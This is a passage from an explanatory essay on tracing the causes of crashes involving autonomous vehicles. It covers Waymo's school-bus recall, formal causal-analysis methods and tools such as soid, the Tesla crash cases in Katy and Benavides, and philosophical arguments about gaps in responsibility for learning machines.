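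No public document shows whether the diagnosis, the fix or its testing fell short. Waymo may have been right about the autumn incidents but missed another reason why its cars pass buses. The diagnosis may have been complete and the fix only partly effective. The tests may have left out the situations in which the cars still failed, and the recall filing describes the testing only as "successful validation". A later software release could have introduced a new fault. These possibilities would need different remedies, and the timing of the incidents is not enough to tell them apart.

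At least one later incident involved a human error. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The board has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo's diagnosis about yielding does not obviously explain this incident, and one case cannot show what caused most of the incidents. It shows that flagging a doubtful situation helps only if the person asked answers correctly.

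In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Waymo cars committed two or three more violations afterward, an official told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Even if the cars had made 100 faultless approaches that day, the true failure rate could still have been up to about 3% by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to approaches in a parking lot. The original fault also occurred only when a car calculated that it was blocking another vehicle, which might never have happened in an empty lot.

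Claims about how often the cars fail are similarly hard to check. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that the company's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Checking either claim requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but even the regulator's total count of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

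Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, while the reports from Atlanta depended on people noticing. If Waymo's cars passed none of the next 3,000 stopped buses they met in view of a working camera, the rule of three would put their violation rate in such encounters below 0.1%, provided the software didn't change.

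## Finding the cause of a particular crash

The toy car is driving at night at 20 m/s towards a stalled van. It starts braking 15 m away, and its speed v when it reaches the van follows from

v² = 20² − 2 × 5 × 15 = 250

The car hits the van at about 15.8 m/s, with 62.5% of its original kinetic energy. By day it would have started braking 60 m from the van and, if it kept the brakes on, stopped 20 m short. With the pulsed braking described earlier, it would still have stopped about half a metre short.

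Finding the cause of a particular crash is a different task from explaining the policy in general. It requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if something had been different, and someone has to choose which difference to consider.

### But-for causes and actual causes

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test. Under this test, A is a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*). Darkness passes this test, but so do several other facts about the crash.

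| What changes | Brakes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 m | Hits the van at 15.8 m/s |
| Daylight | 60 m | Stops 20 m short |
| Day rule also used at night | 60 m | Stops 20 m short |
| Speed of 11 m/s | 15 m | Stops 2.9 m short |
| Speed of 15 m/s | 15 m | Hits the van at 8.7 m/s |
| No van | – | No crash |

The darkness, the night rule, the speed and the van are all but-for causes, and the test does not rank them. In the row for 15 m/s, whether the extra 5 m/s was a cause depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. It caused "a crash at more than 10 m/s" but not "a crash".

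The but-for test also goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. In a standard example that Elimelech and colleagues repeat, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. In another example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match would have been enough to start the fire, so neither is a but-for cause of it.

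Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual cause handles both cases. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, state a simplified version with three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the proposed cause would have changed the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the second condition.

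A cause can consist of several facts together. In the forest, removing both matches prevents the fire, so the two matches form one cause and each is a part of it. The full account also lets an investigator hold other facts as they were while testing the second condition. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause.

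In this account, a fact's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the number of facts in the smallest cause that includes it, so each arsonist's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

Suppose that dirt on the toy car's camera had also hidden the van until it was 15 m away. A better night rule alone would not have prevented the crash, because the car would still have registered the van too late, and nor would a clean lens alone, because of the 15 m rule. The carmaker and the company that cleans the cars could each truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its own failing. On Halpern and Pearl's account, the two failings together are a cause, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. The speed still has a responsibility of 1, since driving at 11 m/s would have prevented the crash alone. These numbers measure how many changes it takes to prevent an outcome, rather than blame.

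### Turning the program into logic

Running a driving program in changed states answers one "what if" question per run. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, instead translate the program into a logical formula, so that a solver can answer for a whole range of states at once. Their tool, soid, works as follows:

1. The investigator takes the state at the critical moment from the car's log and writes it as a list of equations, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its right turn signal is on".
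2. The investigator changes some of these equations, or loosens them into ranges, and names a behaviour to ask about, such as moving into the junction.
3. soid runs the program with symbols in place of the changed numbers. Wherever the program could branch, the run splits. Every path through the program yields a set of conditions and a resulting decision, and joining the paths gives a formula Π for everything the program could do in those states.
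4. A solver called Z3 proves or refutes the investigator's statement.
5. The investigator adds the answer to a list of established facts and uses it to choose the next question.

Judson and colleagues call this loop CLEAR. A person has to run it because nobody has specified everything the car should have done in a form a computer could check. The person also decides when there are enough facts to judge the car's conduct.

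A factual query asks whether the car did something in the logged state. A "might" query asks whether it would do it in at least one of the changed states, and a "would" query asks whether it would do it in all of them. To settle a "would" query, the solver checks whether this statement is always true:

(φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β

Here φ describes the changed states, ¬F excludes the state that actually occurred, and β is the behaviour. If the statement is false, the solver returns a state in which the program does something else. If the answer to a "might" query is yes, the solver returns an example.

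For the toy car, an investigator could ask whether it would continue without braking at night at 20 m/s with the van anywhere from 15 to 60 m away. The solver would prove this. The investigator could then ask whether the car might brake with the van 30 m away if the light were different, and the solver would return daylight. From those two answers, the investigator could locate the fault without reading the code. Unlike a search for minimal counterfactuals, this method lets the investigator choose which states to ask about.

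The investigator also chooses which moment to examine, and a poor choice can hide the fault. soid keeps the history up to that moment and changes only what the program receives then. If the investigator picks the moment when the van is 15 m away, even an honest investigation would find nothing wrong with the policy, because the toy car brakes, which is the best decision left, and the crash can no longer be prevented. The car's last chance to stop was when the van was 40 m away.

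### Three cars that make the same move

Judson and colleagues' main example is a crash at a junction. A self-driving car registers that another car has its right turn signal on. It enters the junction without having the right of way, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The same move fits three very different cars:

- A reasonable car moved because it took the signal to mean that the way would be clear.
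- An impatient car moved with no regard for the risk.
- A crash-seeking car looks for chances to cause collisions, perhaps for insurance fraud, and drives on when it finds none.

The reasonable car and the crash-seeking car would produce the same verbal reason for moving: a crash was unlikely, and going straight on would bring the car closer to its goal. The reason is true of both cars, since the crash-seeking car had found no opportunity to crash there and was moving on. A written reason of the kind driving VLAs produce could therefore be entirely faithful and still not show whether a car was reasonable or crash-seeking.

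Two counterfactual questions do separate them:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have kept it still? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

The crash-seeking car waits in order to bait the other car into passing in front of it.

To test this, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a driving model in Gym-Duckietown, a small driving simulator. All three ran inside the same C program and learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, but from different rewards. The "standard" version lost heavily for crashing and gained from speed, the "impatient" version gained mainly from speed, and the "pathological" version gained a lot from crashes. On an ordinary workstation, soid took these times:

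| Query | Program paths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | 1 | About 4 s |
| Any turn signal | 3 | About 8 s |
| Any turn signal, with a third car outside the junction | 3 | 16 to 17 s |
| Any turn signal, and a range of positions for the other car | 19 | 139 to 280 s |

All three cars moved in the logged state. When the turn signal could vary, only the standard car ever stayed still. When the other car's position could also vary, only the impatient car always moved. These answers therefore identify all three cars. However, the position query is broader than the question about waiting because it does not specify which car arrived first.

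The investigators knew the three candidates in advance, which helped. Suppose there had been a fourth car, designed to drive reasonably but with a software bug that made it read every turn signal as "right". It would have moved whatever the signal was, and it would not have waited if it had arrived first. Queries about it would return the same answers as queries about the impatient car, so an investigator could mistake a bug for recklessness. The investigator could tell the two cars apart by also querying the value the program stored for the signal.

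soid can catch bugs like this because it analyses the whole program and not just the learned model. Judson and colleagues demonstrate this on a health-risk program that expects metric units but receives pounds and inches. The decision tree inside it is correct, so an explanation of the tree alone would miss the fault.

They also describe a hypothetical crash with more than one possible cause. A truck hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car, and the junction's computer wrongly warns the car of a cyclist. The car's own sensors then identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late. If the warning made the car brake, and a correct warning would have made it brake harder, much of the responsibility lies with the junction's computer. If the car ignored the warning and would have ignored a correct one too, the junction computer's mistake made little difference.

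soid's proofs rest on conditions that a real investigation may not meet. The investigator needs the program's code, and the log and the program must match what ran on the road. A manufacturer that altered either could get a flawless proof about the wrong car. The program must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same decision.

Because soid has no model of the surroundings, it can prove what the car would have decided but not what would have happened next. For the toy car, it can prove that the policy would have braked at 50 m by day, but showing that the car would have stopped in time takes a separate calculation.

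Scale is the biggest obstacle. Allowing a range of positions for one other car raised soid's running time from seconds to minutes, and soid does not yet handle deep neural networks. Judson and colleagues suggest adding existing solvers for such networks, but VeriX showed the limits of those solvers on small images with tiny changes in brightness. An end-to-end camera network is therefore well beyond this method for now.

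### Which obstacles mattered

An alternative is to treat the driving network as a black box and rerun the crash in a simulator with parts of the scene removed. Elimelech and colleagues introduced this approach for vehicles, and two papers from October 2026 extend it. Researchers can remove or restore each obstacle separately. After every change, they rerun the simulation and check whether the car still crashes into the same obstacle or close to it.

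*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two results of such a search. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash with all other obstacles removed. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6, so each set is a sufficient explanation. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash. Removing both 1 and 3 does, so those two form a necessary explanation, even though they could not cause the crash by themselves. An engineer needs a sufficient set to reproduce the crash and a necessary set to know what would have prevented it.

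The name "necessary" is slightly misleading, because a crash can have several necessary explanations without any single obstacle in them being indispensable. The definition also counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome. For example, removing obstacles 1 and 3 could in principle keep the car from hitting obstacle 6 but cause it to hit obstacle 9.

The tests used LiteRacer, a simple simulator of a car on an obstructed track, and the more detailed MetaDrive, each with its default neural controller. They covered 100 crashes on each of 15 kinds of track, with 15 to 19 obstacles per crash. The search was not allowed to remove the obstacle the car hit, since removing it would be a trivial answer.

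With 19 obstacles, this leaves 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sets to remove. An exhaustive search tries the smallest sets first and usually stops long before it has tried them all. Yaacov and colleagues' faster method removes random groups of obstacles in 50 trial runs, estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility from the results, and then removes obstacles in that order until the crash disappears. Finally, it puts back any obstacle whose removal wasn't needed to prevent the crash.

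| Simulator and track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and wide | 15 | 161 runs | 52 runs |
| LiteRacer, mixed segments, short and narrow | 19 | 3,169 runs | 2,305 runs |
| MetaDrive, straight | 17 | 1,601 runs | 1,213 runs |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 runs | 324 runs |

The guided search needed fewer runs on every track, but the saving was often small in MetaDrive because estimating responsibility used up much of it. Hundreds or thousands of runs are practical in these simulators, where a separate experiment with 400 runs usually took 7 to 20 minutes. They would take far more computation with a large driving model and realistic camera images.

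A separate experiment moved obstacles instead of removing them, to find a scene close to the original in which the car did not have the same crash. Moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation gave closer scenes than two rival methods on almost every track. On one LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for a method that learns from earlier runs and 1.03 for random changes. Random changes also prevented the crash every time in LiteRacer, so the benefit there was a smaller change to the scene, not a higher success rate.

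The other October paper, by Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, includes distance in the definition of responsibility. An obstacle's responsibility is 1/(1 + D) instead of 1/k, where D is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles was enough to prevent it, so the old measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave them between 0.36 and 0.90, with the three highest scores going to the three obstacles that reproduce the crash by themselves. In tests with 10 to 14 obstacles, finding sufficient explanations took fewer runs with this ranking than with the old one.

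The new scores depend on the units, as minimal counterfactuals do. To avoid the van at night, the toy car would have to drive about 8 m/s slower, which gives its speed a responsibility of 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11. In km/h the same change is about 29, so the responsibility falls to 0.03.

These searches also find causes only among the things they can change. Elimelech and colleagues separate "elements", such as obstacles, from "parameters", which affect the whole scene, and darkness would be a parameter. A search over obstacles in the toy car's crash would return only the van, which is a correct answer but not one the carmaker could act on.

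### When the other driver is part of the cause

Many crashes involve another driver whose decisions nobody can rerun. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) estimate what a driver was trying to achieve and use the estimate to predict what the driver would have done in different circumstances.

They start from one recorded decision, such as slowing down, and simulate the other things the driver could have done. Each simulated result gets a high score if it resembles what really happened and a low score if it doesn't. They then fit weights to a few named features, including lane changes, distance to the car ahead, speed and collision forces, so that the weighted sum matches the scores as well as possible:

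reward = γ₀r₀ + γ₁r₁ + … + γ₄r₄ + γ₅

The weights γ are the driver's reward profile at that moment. A planner then uses them to plan for the driver twice, once in the recorded situation and once in a simulated one where another car did not take a particular action. If the two plans differ enough, the method attributes the driver's action to the other car's. In one recorded scene, a car on a slip road merges just after a car in the main lane speeds up. The planner predicts that without that acceleration, the merging car would have had to slow down first or risk a collision.

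Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes of German motorway traffic, filmed from above. Each scene had two cars close together in the same lane and several unrelated ones, and the task was to find the pair that influenced each other. The method's best F1 score was 0.768, and it found up to 83.5% of the true links. One version of their earlier method, which does not estimate rewards, had a higher F1 score.

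The test only measures whether the method finds the right pair of cars, not the right reason. Howard and colleagues report a failure in which the method correctly linked two cars, but both plans it compared had a car veering off the road. They also had to guess the vehicles' physical properties, which the recordings do not include.

If a reward profile leaves out a relevant feature, investigators can confidently infer the wrong motive. Suppose someone fitted a profile to the toy car as it carried on at night, 30 m from the van. The weights would probably favour speed over distance, making the car look reckless. Because light is not among the features, the planner would predict that the car also carries on by day. When investigators can run the policy, it is better to query it directly. Reward profiles are more useful for the human drivers around the car.

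### Narrowing another road user's options

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, avoid guessing at motives. They measure how far one road user's action reduced the safe options of another. For road users i and j, the measure is

FeAR = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V_actual is the amount of j's possible accelerations, in any direction and of any strength, that would have avoided a collision given what i did. V_expected is what that amount would have been if i had made the normally expected move. A tiny constant prevents division by zero, and the result always lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means i left j fewer safe options than expected.

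In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot's action removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options, so it scores 0.3. Slowing down gives the robot 10% more safe options, so the pedestrian's action scores −0.1. The measure can be counterintuitive. When two paths cross, a road user who speeds up may clear the way sooner and score −0.2, while one who slows down may block the other for longer and score 0.1.

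A car's responsibility value depends on which move it was expected to make. In most of George and colleagues' examples, the expected move is to keep the same speed and direction. The toy car approaching a pedestrian at night at 20 m/s therefore has a responsibility of exactly zero until it brakes, because until then it is doing what was expected. If the expected move is instead to brake for people in the road, the value becomes positive whenever braking would have left the pedestrian more ways to avoid the car. George and colleagues regard choosing acceptable expected moves as an unsolved problem.

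The measure also fails when causes duplicate each other. If two road users close in on a third from both sides and leave no escape, each scores zero, because the other would have caused a collision anyway. Halpern and Pearl's account would give each of them 1/2. The measure covers only a short window and leaves out how the road users got there. In its current form, it also does not account for which way a road user is facing, so it suits pedestrians better than cars. George and colleagues present it as a measure of causal influence, which must be combined with what each party knew and intended before anyone can assign blame.

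### What a replay assumes

Judson, Elimelech, Yaacov and their colleagues studied simulated crashes, and Howard and colleagues used recordings of ordinary traffic. To apply such methods to a real crash, an investigator must first reconstruct it, and errors in the reconstruction can change the cause the investigator finds.

A simulator with the wrong road surface would give the wrong answer about the toy car's crash, even if it ran the policy perfectly. Daylight prevents the crash if the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, so even in daylight, when it brakes 60 m from the van, it hits the van at about 6 m/s. Darkness is then no longer a but-for cause of the crash, though it still made the crash more violent.

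The replay also has to use the software that was in the car, including any layer that checks or overrides the learned policy. A single update can introduce a fault, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, where the company traced the fault to one release. Even the right version may drive differently each time it is run. Nvidia's Alpamayo models start each path from random noise, so an investigator would need the original random numbers or have to run the scene many times and report how often the car crashes. Elimelech and colleagues, by contrast, assume that only the surroundings vary.

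The behavior of other road users is harder to reconstruct, because it would have changed if the car had acted differently. Suppose another car was following the toy car at 20 m/s, 15 m behind. In the daylight version, the toy car brakes at 60 m and misses the van. If the following driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, their car hits the toy car from behind at a relative speed of 5 m/s. If the driver reacts in half a second, there is no collision. We can't tell from the log which would have happened, because the toy car did not brake at 60 m that night.

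The same difficulty arises when investigators ask whether a good driver could have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, generated simulated collisions and compared the driving system with three models of competent driving. A model used in United Nations rules could have avoided 88.7% of the collisions, a Japanese model 79.7%, and a set of safe-distance rules called RSS 97.1%. All three could have avoided 73.8%, and none 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% were avoidable depends on which model the investigator chooses.

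## What explanations can show about responsibility for a crash

Knowing what caused a crash is not enough to decide who should pay for it or whether anyone did wrong. Courts break responsibility into narrower questions, and answering some of them takes far more evidence about a policy than answering others. Suppose the owner of the van sues over the toy car's night-time crash.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Is an account of one decision enough? |
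|---|---|---|
| Who was driving? | A log of which system was on and which pedals a person pressed | Yes, and the log alone may do |
| What caused the harm? | The log, plus reruns with the light, speed or braking rule changed | Only in part |
| Was the car defective? | How it brakes at night at all speeds, compared with what people expect or with a better design | Rarely |
| Was the danger foreseeable? | Gaps in the test data, earlier incidents, warnings from regulators | No |
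| Was anyone negligent or reckless? | What the engineers and managers knew, and what they did about it | No |

The last two questions are about people, so even a perfect explanation of the policy would not settle them. Two carmakers could sell the same toy car with the same 15 m rule, though one never tested fast night driving and the other tested it, saw the car hit a dummy at nearly 16 m/s, and sold it anyway. Every explanation of the policy would be identical for both companies, so only the second company's test records and emails would show that it behaved far worse.

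### Pedal data in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The NTSB confirmed in its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but data from the car showed that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph where the limit is 30 mph.

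A pedal reading, a speed and a record of the system's status were enough to show that a person had taken control of the car's speed, so nobody had to explain what the network was computing.

The log doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal. It could look the same whether a driver floored the pedal on purpose, which is reckless in a residential street, or lost consciousness with a foot on it and may not be to blame at all. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver told police about passing out while using Autopilot, and investigators found searches on the driver's phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches are weak evidence of intent, since a driver can want more aggressive software without deciding to accelerate to 70 mph. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering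 Katy.

The Next Web also wrote that the NTSB had found that the driver caused the crash, but the board's report lists the probable cause as still under investigation.

Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy was the first to publish the pedal figures, posting them on X within days of the crash and adding that the accelerator was still down afterwards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The NTSB's report later matched his post. This confirmation is useful because the NTSB has no stake in the outcome, but both accounts rely on data from the same car. Security footage provides a separate check on the car's path.

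ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that the victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver. In a claim against Tesla, the family could accept all the pedal data and still question why the car let someone accelerate to 70 mph towards a house. A court would have to look far beyond this crash to answer that, because a car designed to ignore a floored pedal would also ignore it when a driver is accelerating out of danger.

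### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

An earlier crash in Key Largo, Florida, shows how a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver pressed the accelerator. The facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided what evidence a jury could hear.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, on a two-lane road at night. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there. McGee pressed the accelerator, by no more than 20%, and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

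The driver controlled the speed and Autopilot controlled the steering, so there was no simple answer to who was driving. The two sides also disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking was still available.

Video from the car, marked with what its software had detected, became important evidence. The car had detected the stop sign 61 m ahead, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked vehicle, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. At 62 mph, a car covers 61 m in 2.2 seconds. To stop in that distance, it must brake at about 6.3 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road.

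Nobody established why the car failed to brake. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed to trigger independently. The plaintiffs called the relationship between the systems "opaque". Tesla argued that an expert who did not know how the systems interacted could not reliably call them defective. The judge, Beth Bloom, held that "such an explanation is unnecessary", because an expert can reliably testify that a product did not perform as a reasonable consumer would have expected. The defect claim therefore went to the jury without that explanation.

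The plaintiffs' main defect theories concerned kinds of situations. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the system did too little to keep them attentive. The manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

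The evidence about attention came from three months of logs. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, each time for the rest of the drive. But McGee could restore it by stopping, shifting into Park and setting off again, which took 2.5 minutes on average. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, argued that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash, either because Autopilot would have been unavailable or because McGee would have been more careful to keep it. Tesla replied that a different lockout rule would have changed when the earlier lockouts happened. Bloom found this persuasive but admitted Moore's opinion anyway, because expert evidence has to be reliable but not certain.

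Both experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot. The case could still continue under Florida law, because an injury can have several legal causes. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injuries.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found against Tesla and awarded about $243 million, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, so its compensatory damages were 33% of the $129 million in total losses, with $19.47 million going to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The other $200 million was punitive damages.

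The 33% is a judgement about blame, unlike the degrees of responsibility in the previous section. If more attention from McGee would have prevented the crash, and so would better braking by the car, each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

The parties also fought over evidence from outside the crash. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) describes the central pretrial dispute as one over the use of other Autopilot incidents and NTSB reports. Tesla complained afterwards that the jury had heard about unrelated crashes. The plaintiffs used other crashes to show that Tesla could have foreseen this one, which no explanation of the car's behaviour in Key Largo could have shown.

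In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal was pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's share of those damages would be about $128 million. The appeal could change the law described here, especially on how far a carmaker has to guard against careless drivers.

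### Whether one case can establish fault

The two crashes help to test a tempting argument about explanations:

1. Fault concerns how a system behaves across cases.
2. A local explanation covers only one case.
3. Therefore, a local explanation cannot establish fault.

The first premise fits design defects well, but not every kind of fault. To decide whether the toy car's night rule is a bad design, a court has to consider the rule at many speeds and distances. But a human driver who runs a red light may be negligent even after thirty years of perfect driving, because the court compares that one act with what a careful driver would have done. Courts could judge a driverless car's manoeuvre the same way. A manufacturing defect can also affect a single car, such as one that left the factory with a loose camera.

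A Shapley attribution describes a single state, but a formal proof can start from one logged state and cover a range of states around it, so the second premise doesn't hold for all local explanations. The tool soid used questions about such ranges to distinguish a reasonable car from an impatient one and a crash-seeking one, even though all three had made the same move.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong, because a single case can refute a general claim. If the toy car's maker advertises that it will stop for any stationary obstacle on a dry road, the log of one crash into a van is enough to prove the claim false. The same reasoning applies to a legal duty that holds every time. One proven pass of a stopped school bus is a violation, however many buses the car has stopped for.

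An explanation of one successful stop cannot prove that the car stops reliably. The same limit applies when a carmaker uses a local explanation in its defence. The car may have braked late because glare hid the van, but that is a poor excuse if it brakes late on every dark road. A court would need to know how the car brakes without glare.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. An explanation supports a finding about a class of states only if its validity region covers that class. Most local explanations don't meet this condition for design defects without more queries, tests or records.

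### Liability without an explanation

The reasons for a car's decision can still matter under strict product liability. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, which removes the last question in the table above, but the question about defects remains. Florida law still requires a defect that caused the injury, and it does not require a manufacturer to build the safest possible product.

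Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further for covered vehicles. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person without proof of a defect. In the toy car's crash, the van's owner would need neither a heatmap nor an expert on neural networks. But the Act lets the insurer recover its money from anyone else who was liable, so the question of a defect may move to a second dispute, between companies with larger legal budgets than the van's owner.

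Some courts also let a jury infer a defect from the malfunction itself, without identifying the faulty part, if a product fails during normal use in a way that sound products don't. This inference remains important in Florida. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, August 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

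The inference of a defect is strongest when the failure is hard to explain any other way. A driverless car that hits a stationary van on a clear, dry road looks defective to almost anyone, but one that hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck does not, because a car without a defect might have hit the pedestrian too. Other courts require more than evidence of a malfunction when software is involved. Because the plaintiff had no expert, a New York federal court dismissed a claim that a Tesla touchscreen had caused a crash. It held that defect claims about complex software and vehicle controls require competent expert testimony, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

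The most serious objection is that statistics could replace explanations. If a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, perhaps it doesn't matter why any one car acted as it did. This objection is incomplete, as some invented figures for the toy car illustrate.

| Driving | Share of miles | Toy car, crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, at night | 0.5% | 20 | 1 |
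| All other | 99.5% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 100% | 0.3 | 1 |

The toy car is 70% safer than human drivers overall and twenty times more dangerous on fast roads at night. Both facts are relevant, but the overall figure is a poor defence in a lawsuit about a crash on a fast road at night. Under Florida's risk-utility test, the question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. If the day rule brought the rate on fast roads at night down to 1, it would prevent nearly a third of the toy car's crashes. An engineer would think to examine those roads separately only after learning or suspecting that the car brakes differently there, and a good explanation could raise that suspicion.

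Statistics can prove a defect without an explanation, at least for a recall. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government can establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause. A regulator with data on thousands of cars may therefore find it quicker to count failures than to explain them, but an injured person rarely has such data.

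### Matthias's responsibility gap

So far, someone has always been available to pay or to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that learning machines can leave nobody who is responsible. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker decides how it behaves, and the operator decides how to use it.
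3. A learning machine develops rules that no one wrote, and in some situations neither maker nor operator can predict or control what it does.
4. In those situations, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using machines that learn, which did not seem realistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

The first premise requires knowledge that is too specific. The toy car seems to fit the argument, because no engineer chose the 15 m rule and perhaps none knew about it. But the engineers could have known that their training data contained no fast night driving, and that networks often behave badly in situations missing from their data. A haulage company that sends an untrained driver out at night cannot predict the exact mistake either, and few people would excuse the company for that reason.

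Nyholm (2018) gives a similar reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, arguing that an automated car acts in collaboration with people who set its goals, supervise it, and can update or withdraw it, so responsibility belongs with those people. This argument works well when a company monitors its fleet and ignores a problem, but less well for the first crash of a kind that competent testing would not have revealed.

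Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that blame is only one way people hold each other responsible. They can also demand answers and require changes, even when no one deserves punishment. After the school-bus incidents, for example, regulators could demand data and a remedy from Waymo without first deciding whether an engineer had been careless.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). Explanations bear most directly on the accountability gaps, because a company that cannot say what its policy does cannot properly answer an injured person or a regulator. They do little to close the culpability gap if everyone took reasonable care.

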